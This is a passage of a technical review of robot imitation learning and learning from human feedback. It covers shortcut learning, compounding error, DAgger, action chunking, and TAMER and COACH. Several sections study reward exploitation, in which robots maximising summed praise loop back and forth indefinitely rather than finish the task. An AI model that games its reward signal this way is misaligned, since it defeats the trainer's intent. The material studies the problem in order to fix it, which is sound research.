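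Liu and colleagues tested PerturBot on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container, using 50 fixed arrangements. The robot succeeded in 42% with ordinary fine-tuning and 84% with PerturBot. Each change alone gave between 52% and 56%, within the margin of error of the baseline, but the combined gain is too large to be chance. In separate trials, PerturBot reduced how often the robot reached for a distractor from 68% to 20%, and how often it lifted after an empty grasp from 82% to 24%.

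Removing the wrist camera reduced reaches for distractors further, to 12%, but overall success fell to 26%. Ignoring useful information can keep a policy from being distracted, so Liu and colleagues devised a score that penalises it. The score compares the policy's predicted actions before and after edits that should change the action, such as naming another object, and edits that shouldn't, such as adding an object out of the way. Across 36 trained policies, the score tracked failures caused by shortcuts much better than the success rate did (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.31).

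The method needs failed attempts and accurate descriptions, and relabelling can't add behaviour that nobody recorded. If no recording shows the robot reopening its gripper after an empty grasp and trying again, PerturBot can't teach it to do so.

### Scrubbing the task from the image

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, change the training loss rather than the data. In their main test, they trained VLAs on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A policy that had learned to identify the task by its camera angle would then do the wrong task. π0 did the wrong task in 99% of the swapped trials and never completed the one it was given.

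Their remedy, task scrubbing, attaches a small classifier to the part of the network that processes images. The classifier averages the image features and tries to identify the task from them. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets how much it counts. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its error. But before the correction signal passes back into the image-processing layers, the method reverses its sign, so those layers change in whatever way makes the classifier's job harder. The approach resembles Wen and colleagues' second network, with the task in place of the previous action.

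Task scrubbing doesn't erase the task from the image features, because a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the features keep shifting during training and become an unreliable guide to the task, so the policy comes to depend on the instruction, which stays the same.

In the swapped trials, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on the original pairings. On a real robot, one version of SmolVLA had always chosen the side suggested by the cup's colour and the background, but after scrubbing it followed the instruction in every swapped trial. Scrubbing worked less well on π0.5. The model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs, and its average success rate on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

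Every test involved only two tasks. With many tasks, the objects in view are often a legitimate clue to what the robot should do, and scrubbing might interfere with its use of that clue. Gerigk and colleagues also chose $w$ separately for each model and setting, partly based on performance in swapped trials. Developers who don't know which shortcut their robot has learned can't run those trials, so their gains would probably be smaller.

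### Would more varied data be enough?

The obvious remedy for all these shortcuts is more varied data. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on increasing numbers of demonstrations and found that adding more data of the same kind does little.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Success, PerturBot | Reaches for distractor, ordinary | Reaches for distractor, PerturBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 48% | 74% | 38% |
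| 250 | 36% | 66% | 70% | 28% |
| 500 | 42% | 84% | 68% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 96% | 66% | 14% |

With ordinary training, eight times as many demonstrations raised the robot's success rate by 18 points but barely reduced its tendency to reach for distractors.

Variety helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the action. Rewording the instructions gave 44% success, barely above the 42% baseline, because the new wording still accompanied the same actions. Placing distractors anywhere in the wrist image, including in the path of the grasp, gave 40%, because the recorded movement was then sometimes wrong.

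Hou and Zhao tried the right kind of variety by training π0.5 on several tasks that start from the same scene. Training on demonstrations of a single new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%. When they added the other 39 original tasks to the training data, success on the new tasks dropped to 4%. Training on 16 new tasks from three groups of scenes lowered success on those tasks from 26.2% to 6.2%.

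These results suggest that a modest amount of varied data won't fix the problem, though a larger effort might. Hou and Zhao trained on a single graphics card with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and tested each task 5 or 10 times. The model may have had too little capacity or training to learn 16 tasks at once.

Data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same data differ in how often they take shortcuts. In Gerigk and colleagues' test with swapped camera angles, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of trials and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, in none. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA made it take the shortcut too. SmolVLA isn't immune to every shortcut, since it was one of the three models that followed the scene instead of the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A developer would have to test each model for each suspected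 shortcut, and a robot that passes may still ignore a spoken correction in a scene nobody tested.

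## Small errors that grow, and training on the robot's own mistakes

A policy can fail even when its teachers were careful and it learned no misleading shortcuts, because even slight inaccuracy is enough to cause compounding error. The damage depends mainly on whether the robot can get back on course.

### How fast errors add up

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the policy picks a wrong action with probability $e$ in situations like those in its demonstrations. Each wrong step costs 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $e$. In the worst case, the robot never returns to familiar situations and every later step is wrong too, so one mistake costs at most $T$. Adding this up over the $T$ steps at which the first mistake could come gives

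$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\cdot T \;=\; eT^2 .$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of $T$. If the robot instead needs at most $u$ steps to get back on course after each mistake, the bound becomes $uTe$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

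Take $e = 0.001$ and $T = 300$, which is ten seconds of movement for a robot that performs 30 actions a second. If mistakes are permanent, step $t$ is right only when all $t$ choices so far were right, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{300}\big(1-0.999^{\,t}\big)\approx 41 .$$

If the robot always recovers at the next step, the expected number of wrong steps is $300 \times 0.001 = 0.3$. If it never recovers, the average is 41 because about 74% of attempts contain no mistake and the other 26% go wrong for 158 steps on average. Doubling the task to 600 steps raises the average from 41 to 149 without recovery, but only from 0.3 to 0.6 with it.

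A robot can recover from an error only if recovery is physically possible and its policy can choose the right actions from the new position. Recovery is possible when a cup stands a centimetre off target, but not when it has smashed. A low error rate on the demonstrations is no evidence that the policy can recover, because a skilled teacher seldom needs to and so seldom demonstrates how. For this reason, the $e$ in Ross and colleagues' $uTe$ bound is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches.

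### ALVINN's shifted images

Engineers ran into this problem with self-driving vehicles long before anyone had proved the bound. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using camera images. By 1991 it could learn to steer along a stretch of road from a few minutes of human driving. But a person who drives well stays near the middle of the lane, so the network got no examples of how to return from the edge.

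Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van were too far to one side or pointing the wrong way. A simple geometric model supplied the correct steering for each new image. Pomerleau had considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but swerving in traffic is dangerous, and the network would have learned to swerve as well as to recover unless someone switched off the training during each swerve.

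This worked because a road is nearly flat and the way back to its centre can be calculated from geometry. No such calculation gives the right response when a yellow cup has caught on the rim of a red one. A more general approach is to add noise to some of the expert's movements while recording, so that the expert has to deal with small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this adds examples of deviations in the directions where errors would grow fastest, which a perfect demonstration may never include.

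### DAgger

Shifted images and added noise both require engineers to guess which deviations the robot will make. Ross and colleagues let the robot find them itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record the situations it gets into.
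3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken.
4. Add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep whichever policy performed best in validation.

In an optional version, the expert chooses some of the actions in the early rounds, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps the poor early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

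Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, one of them a kart race on a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a policy learned to steer from the screen images. Ordinary behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled moments, the kart no longer fell off the track.

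In the other game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, a bad habit the expert had never demonstrated. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no recording showed what to do right next to an obstacle. During DAgger's later rounds, the expert labelled these situations and Mario learned to get free. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, he covered 2,980 on average, or 3,030 when the expert chose some of the early actions. Ross and colleagues suggest that the version without the expert's help did worse because it collected too many near-identical moments of Mario stuck in one place.

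DAgger also comes with a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, let $\pi^*$ be the expert, and let $e_N$ be the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. If $N$ is large enough, roughly in proportion to $uT$, then at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uTe_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. The argument rests on a property called *no regret*: over many rounds, the average error of the successive policies approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Each policy's error counts in the situations that it produced itself. If the average is low, at least one policy must do well in its own situations, and that is the condition for the $uTe$ bound.

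The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which deep networks don't have. The policy must also be able to fit all the expert's labels at once, or $e_N$ stays high. The most important assumption is that the expert can recover from mistakes, because DAgger can only teach recoveries that the expert knows how to make. In the bound, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a dropped glass ends the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to growing with the square of the task's length.

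### Labelling without control

The planning program that taught Mario could label any situation correctly, but people find this much harder. A driver normally turns the wheel, watches how the car responds and adjusts. In DAgger's usual form, the robot's policy is driving, so turning the wheel doesn't affect the car and the person has to imagine the result. Labels can also arrive late. If a robot takes 30 actions a second and the teacher reacts half a second late, each correction is attached to a situation 15 steps after the one it was meant for.

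In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues cite earlier findings that people mislabel situations and get tired under these conditions. They propose to measure each teacher's errors and correct for them. Participants watched 16 prepared drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A planning program had computed the correct steering at each moment, so a network could learn whether each person tended to steer too early or too late, and too much or too little. The network then adjusted that person's labels in a new task.

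In the main experiment, participants taught a simulated car to drive to an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Cars trained on adjusted labels reached the ball more often than cars trained with plain DAgger or behaviour cloning, and participants trusted them more. The method assumes that people make the same kind of error from one task to the next, which was fairly safe here because the test drive resembled the 16 used for calibration. Many later versions of DAgger avoid the problem by having the person take over the controls.

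### When the length of the task stops mattering

The $eT^2$ bound was long a standard argument for using DAgger instead of plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning does not have this disadvantage under some conditions.

They count faulty attempts instead of faulty steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the teacher at least once during an attempt. Until the first disagreement, an attempt by the policy is identical to one by the teacher, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control. This means that the teacher's recordings are enough to estimate it, even though the policy will later find itself in situations that the recordings lack. If the total reward for an attempt is at most $R$, a faulty attempt loses at most $R$, and the average loss is at most $R\rho$ however long the task is. With $n$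 demonstrations and a choice among $|\Pi|$ possible policies, cloning with the log loss described earlier then guarantees

$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $J_R$ is the expected total reward. The number of steps does not appear.

The earlier example, where $\rho$ was 26%, shows how this fits with the older bound. If the task doubles to 600 steps and $e$ stays at 0.001, the robot makes 149 wrong steps on average. But each demonstration is now twice as long, so the same number of demonstrations contains twice as many lessons. When one rule covers the whole task, those extra lessons can halve $e$ to 0.0005. Then $\rho$ stays at 26% and the robot makes 82 wrong steps out of 600 on average, the same share as 41 out of 300. The older bound was correct, but it treated $e$ as fixed, regardless of how long the demonstrations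 were.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The policy uses the same weights throughout the task. If it had to learn a separate rule for every step, longer recordings would add no lessons for any one rule.
- One of the available policies matches the teacher exactly. Otherwise some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and its cost can grow with $T$ again.
- The teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. With a teacher who varies, the loss may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

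Foster and colleagues met these conditions in their experiments by having neural networks imitate other networks of the same design. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably hurt performance in controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game. Performance fell with length, however, in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

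Under these conditions, no interactive method can beat cloning for every class of policies, though DAgger can do better in particular cases. In one constructed example, the teacher's first move is very hard to copy, but the second move can easily correct any error in it. Cloning has to learn the hard move, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct it. A robot may also be unable to match its teacher because the teacher sees more than it does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that saw only part of the situation and imitated experts that saw all of it, and DAgger performed best in every task.

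### When errors grow exponentially

A robot arm cannot meet the condition of exact agreement. If the teacher moves a joint to 31.40 degrees and the policy moves it to 31.42, they disagree, so by a strict count $\rho$ is 100% in every attempt. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this is unavoidable in general. From $n$ examples, a policy may learn to come within about $1/n$ of the right action and still almost never match it exactly. The $eT^2$ bound also counts exact matches, so it gives no useful guarantee here either. The outcome depends on whether a small deviation shrinks or grows.

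A simplified version of their argument shows why demonstrations may not settle this. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from the correct path. At each step, the physics of the task multiplies $x$ by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the policy then adds a correction $kx$:

$$x_{t+1} = (\pm 1.05 + k)\,x_t .$$

The teacher knows which sign applies and keeps $x$ at zero, so the recordings look the same in both cases. Choosing $k=-1.05$ removes the deviation if the sign is positive but multiplies it by −2.1 if the sign is negative. With $k=0$, the deviation grows by 5% a step in either case, so an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 13 millimetres after 100 steps. Every choice of $k$ lets the deviation grow in at least one case.

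The main theorem is more surprising, because it covers systems in which deviations would die away if the robot did nothing. In the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, matching the teacher in the recorded situations forces any smooth, deterministic policy to react badly in some nearby situations. The policy's error in use is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. When they simulated such a system, random actions did better than every policy they trained. As training went on, the cloned policy performed worse even though its error on unseen recordings went down.

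The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible because they cover different cases. Foster and colleagues show what is possible when a policy can copy the teacher exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider policies that can only come close, and their result describes the worst case. Most robots' tasks aren't designed to produce that worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

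The 2025 paper also finds that ordinary cloning limits compounding error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the correct path. ALVINN's shifted images and the added noise both provide this spread. In the constructed system, policies that carry out several actions at a time, or whose randomness depends on the situation, can also avoid exponential growth. But if a system is unstable when left alone, there are some tasks where no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid this growth.

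### Measuring whether errors shrink

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured what happens to small errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At a chosen moment, the test changed one action by about as much as the policy's typical error. It then compared the altered run with an unaltered one and fitted a growth rate $\lambda$ to the distance $d_j$ between them after $j$ steps:

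$$\log d_j \approx \alpha + \lambda j .$$

A positive $\lambda$ means the error grows. In one version of the test, the robot played out the rest of its planned actions without looking again. In the other, it replanned at every step, which gave it a chance to correct itself.

Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, when the robot acted without looking again, errors grew more often than they shrank. Replanning seldom made growing errors clearly shrink. In human demonstrations of moving a can, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step, which compounds to 24% over the 24 steps measured. For fitting a square nut over a peg, it was 0.017, or 50% over 24 steps. Extending these rates to a whole task would exaggerate the danger, because Goyal found that most of the growth comes early.

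These figures are far below the 5% a step in the worst-case theorem, but they suggest that a cloned policy can't be relied on to correct itself just because it observes the scene often. They also weaken one explanation for the success of action chunks. Zhang and colleagues proved that long chunks keep errors under control if deviations die away during a chunk, but that rarely happened in these tasks.

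### Why looking less often can help

Most current robots carry out much of a chunk of actions before they look again. This is puzzling, since a robot that looks more often should notice its errors sooner. The usual explanation is compounding error, where a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this against another explanation, that teachers act on memories the robot doesn't have.

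In their main task, a simulated robot picked up a table leg and screwed it into the table top. They programmed two teachers. One chose each action using only the current and previous moments. The other followed a hidden plan, paused for up to 16 steps before moving on, and sometimes lined up the leg several times before inserting it. The policies took the two latest images as input, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before predicting again.

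Policies trained on the first teacher did best when they took a new observation after every action, while those trained on the second teacher or on a human did best when they carried out several actions between observations. The same contrast between human teachers and teachers without memory appeared in three other tasks.

The failures happen because two images don't show how long a pause has lasted or how many times the robot has already lined up the leg. Each time the robot looks, lining up the leg again is a reasonable copy of what the teacher did, so it may hover there until time runs out. It picks up this bad habit from demonstrations in which nothing went wrong. Carrying out a longer sequence of actions gets it past the point where it would otherwise keep lining up the leg.

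Zeng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations to measure the role of compounding error. With only 100, even the policy trained on the teacher without memory did best when it carried out 4 actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error was decisive. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions changed only slightly. They tested this only on the table-leg task, so the threshold may differ for other tasks.

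If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more of the past should solve it. With 16 or 20 images instead of 2, policies trained on the human teacher's demonstrations did best when they took in new images after every one or two actions. The researchers then tried two delicate tasks on a real robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag.

| Images seen | Actions before looking again | Single pill | Paper slip |
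|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the best setting may have beaten the second best by luck. Luck is less likely to explain why, in both tasks, frequent looks hurt the policy with a short memory and helped the one with a longer memory. The policy succeeded less often with 12 images than with 8, probably because it needed more data to learn from the extra images.

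These results seem to conflict with the copycat problem, in which giving policies a view of the past led them to repeat their previous action. Zeng and colleagues argue that larger datasets and better network designs have made long histories much safer to use. Some of their networks process recent and older images separately. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the output of the part that handles recent images, so that the policy can't rely on it alone.

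In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached a partly similar conclusion in a different way. In 90 LIBERO tasks, a person's action was easiest to predict from the scene as it looked ten steps earlier. A policy that picked one action at a time from an image that old did at least as well as one that carried out chunks. Learning to predict actions at many different delays also helped, which works like combining the predictions of several policies.

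Lazzati and colleagues give compounding error a larger role than Zeng and colleagues do, arguing that an older image reflects fewer of the robot's latest mistakes. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations per task, half as many as the smallest set in the table-leg experiment.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove compounding error directly, using a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over shortly before a failure. Over three rounds, they added 120 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations. The robot got better at inserting and screwing in the leg, but policies taught by the teacher with the hidden plan still lined it up again and again. The corrections came from the same teacher and had the same pauses and repetitions, so the researchers suspect they reinforced the habit.

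## Habits created by praise and punishment

People who can't steer a robot well can often judge whether it is doing well. Teaching by reward and punishment, which Alan Turing discussed for machines in 1950, needs only that judgement and a way to express it, such as two buttons. Engineers must decide how a button press should change the policy. The simplest choice is to count each press as a reward and let reinforcement learning maximise the total. This can create a bad habit even if the person judges every action correctly.

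### The robot that never finishes

Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the attempt ends when the robot arrives. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. If the robot steps forward, it earns 1 and the attempt is over. If it steps back, it loses 0.5, but it can then step forward for another +1, which is worth 0.9 because it comes one step later. The robot is now where it started and can do the same again. Going back and forth for ever earns

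$$(-0.5+0.9)\,(1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots)=\frac{-0.5+0.9}{1-0.81}\approx 2.1 .$$

This is more than twice the reward for finishing, so a robot that maximises the total never finishes.

The outcome depends on how much the robot values future reward. Finishing is worth 1 in every row of this table.

| Discount factor | Value of going back and forth | Does the robot finish? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Yes |
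| 0.75 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | No |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | No |
| 1 | Grows without limit | No |

With a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, and steps forward. Above about 0.82, it loops instead. At 0.9, the trainer could also break the loop by giving more than 2.1 for arriving, or by taking away more than 0.71 for each step back. Without discounting, no reward for arriving would be large enough to break the loop.

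### How people use praise

Trainers tend to praise more than they punish. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, to bake a cake. Players used the mouse to send her messages of praise or blame, which a standard reinforcement learning program treated as positive or negative rewards. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. Some said they thought she would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that players gave up on blame because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

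Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also found that 45 of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car gave more praise than punishment. The other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

To find out whether this causes loops, Knox and Stone used feedback from the 19 people who had taught the car, which had to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They modelled each person's feedback and trained new cars to maximise the predicted feedback, using discount factors from 0 (ignoring future feedback) to 1 (no discounting). At 1, the cars trained on all 19 models ended up with the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. Yet every model predicted more approval for the car trained at 1 than for the car trained at 0. Knox and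 Stone watched five of the failing cars, and all five were repeating a loop.

The 19 people had originally taught cars that ignored future reward, and they might have judged differently if their cars had started looping. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people teach a simulated robot to cross a small grid, with one of five discount factors in place from the start. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robots reached the goal. Feedback from 35 of the 42 people created at least one loop that a robot could keep repeating to gain more reward. These 35 included half of the people who punished more than they praised.

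Sophie's program used a discount factor of 0.75, which may help explain why only one of the 18 players failed to teach her to bake the cake. Most players also used praise to tell Sophie what to do next, even though the instructions described all messages as feedback on what she had done. Players could attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. This could only mean "use this next", because leaving an empty bowl on the shelf is no part of baking a cake. But the program credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf. When a later version of the game added a separate signal for pointing out objects, players needed about half as many attempts to teach the task.

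### Payment or message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people intend praise as a reward or as a message that an action was right. In their first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves by cartoon dogs on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden.

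The participants also said which sequences of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would like. This let the researchers identify rewarding loops without assuming, for example, that one treat makes up for one shock. According to these answers, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that would make going in circles rewarding for a dog. Fifteen people mostly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

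People might stop giving such feedback once they saw a learner exploiting it. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran three further studies, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to feedback over ten simulated days. Some learners maximised total reward. Others used the feedback as evidence about the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher had in mind:

$$P(\pi^*\mid \text{feedback})\;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*),$$

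where $f_i$ is the feedback for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose such a learner thinks "forward" and "back" are equally likely to be right, and expects praise for nine in ten right actions and one in ten wrong ones. After one word of praise for stepping forward, it is 90% sure that forward is right, and after a second it is almost 99% sure. More praise makes it surer still but gives it no reason to go back and collect the same praise again.

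People taught every type of learner to stay on the path. They could also teach a learner to enter the house if it treated feedback as evidence, but they often failed if it maximised reward, because it stayed on the path and collected praise. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people did at teaching it. They didn't reduce their praise when a learner exploited it, and in the first of the three studies they gave more praise to learners that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. The pattern was similar when the learner was a cartoon child.

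Simulated teachers could teach the task to every type of learner that maximised reward by giving a large reward only for arriving and punishing wrong moves. But these learners had no reason of their own to save effort, which makes looping more attractive than it would be for many real learners. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 from the robot's reward at every step would lower the value of the loop from 2.1 to 0.1 and that of finishing from 1 to 0.8, so the robot would finish. Engineers can add such a penalty, but they must choose its size without knowing how generously people will praise.

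### TAMER: acting on the judgement directly

If praise means "that was right", a robot can simply do whatever it expects the trainer to approve of. This is the idea behind TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The program keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the feedback that the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. At each step, it does the following:

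1. Collect any feedback the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is some, compare it with the model's prediction and adjust the model to reduce the difference. If there is none, leave the model alone, because the trainer may be satisfied or may not be paying attention.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted feedback, $a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat H(s,a')$.

People take time to react, so when a robot makes several decisions a second, the program divides each piece of feedback among the actions the robot took in the moments before.

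TAMER amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, so it finishes in the earlier example. Knox and Stone argue that ignoring future feedback loses little, because the trainer has already considered where each action leads. Ignoring future feedback also makes learning fast. In an earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), programs taught this way cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game of Tetris, about ten times sooner than the best programs that learned alone.

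The drawback is that the robot learns what to do but not what the task is for. It can't discover a better route than the one the trainer approves of, or work out another if that one is blocked. The trainer also has to judge the steps along the way, because if feedback comes only on arrival, a robot two steps from the goal has nothing to guide it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared learning programs on a simulated grid and found that TAMER did poorly when the feedback was ordinary reward, which is meant to be added up over time.

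Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried to keep the robot's foresight but prevent the loop by changing what happens at the goal. In the original set-up, praise stops when the robot arrives, so the robot has a reason to delay arriving. If arriving instead starts a new attempt and the robot keeps adding up its reward across attempts, always moving forward earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ in the example, compared with 2.1 for going back and forth.

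This let the programs learn successfully with future reward weighted heavily. But the tests used simple tasks in which the program could update its estimates for every situation equally often. In larger tasks, a program may have to concentrate its updates on situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction, excess praise caused problems again.

### When praise weakens a good habit

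Treating praise as a fixed score for an action can lead a robot to stop doing what it was just praised for. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then taught it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

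Praise can act as a punishment in TAMER because TAMER adds up rewards given in quick succession. Suppose the model has learned to predict a total of 5 for staying and 2 for moving. If the trainer then gives a single reward of 1 for staying, to encourage more of it, the model lowers its estimate for staying, and moving can end up with the higher estimate.

TAMER is based on the assumption that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that was supposed to take the shortest route around a forbidden area. Participants first watched two runs. Some saw the dog walk straight through the area, others saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third group saw it take the best route. On the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. Feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50, averaged 9.8 from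 people who had seen it do worse, −18.3 from those who had seen it do the same, and −10.8 from those who had seen it do better.

Their alternative to TAMER is COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), which treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the robot's current behaviour. In reinforcement learning this comparison is called the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

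Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the robot nearly always takes the worst route, switching to the middle one has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and deserves blame. An action that the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, so the trainer can stop commenting on it.

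COACH changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in proportion to the feedback $f$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the rule in a simple form, which for a single action is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise always strengthens the action it is credited to, and silence changes nothing. In the example with the goal one step away, stepping forward becomes more likely and stepping back less so. Since this basic rule doesn't add later praise to the value of stepping back, the robot learns to finish.

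MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it often forgot earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to give the kind of praise COACH is designed for, so the test is weak evidence of how lay users would do.

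COACH needs a trainer who keeps track of what the robot usually does. The proof that it settles on a good policy (though not necessarily the best one) assumes that feedback matches the advantage, but people's feedback matches it only roughly. The dog that repeated its roundabout route should have received feedback of about zero, but people gave it −18.3. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the dog performed perfectly for seven days, and people's praise for its correct steps shrank but stayed well above zero.

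Extra praise does no harm if the robot always takes the right action anyway, but praising everything is a problem. If both directions along a path earn +1, COACH's changes cancel out on average and the robot doesn't learn which way to go. The 16 people who praised almost any step onto the path would have taught the robot to stay on the path but not to reach the house.

The loop can also return if feedback is applied to earlier actions. The version of COACH on the wheeled robot did this, with less weight for older actions. This helps a trainer reward a whole sequence. But if more than half the value of praise for a step forward also goes to the step back before it, the praise outweighs the −0.5 and strengthens stepping back. For ordinary praise, the weight fell to about a fifth within a second, which limits the danger. For a special "+4" button, the weight was still above 80% after a minute,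 so a trainer who used the button after a detour would have rewarded the detour too.

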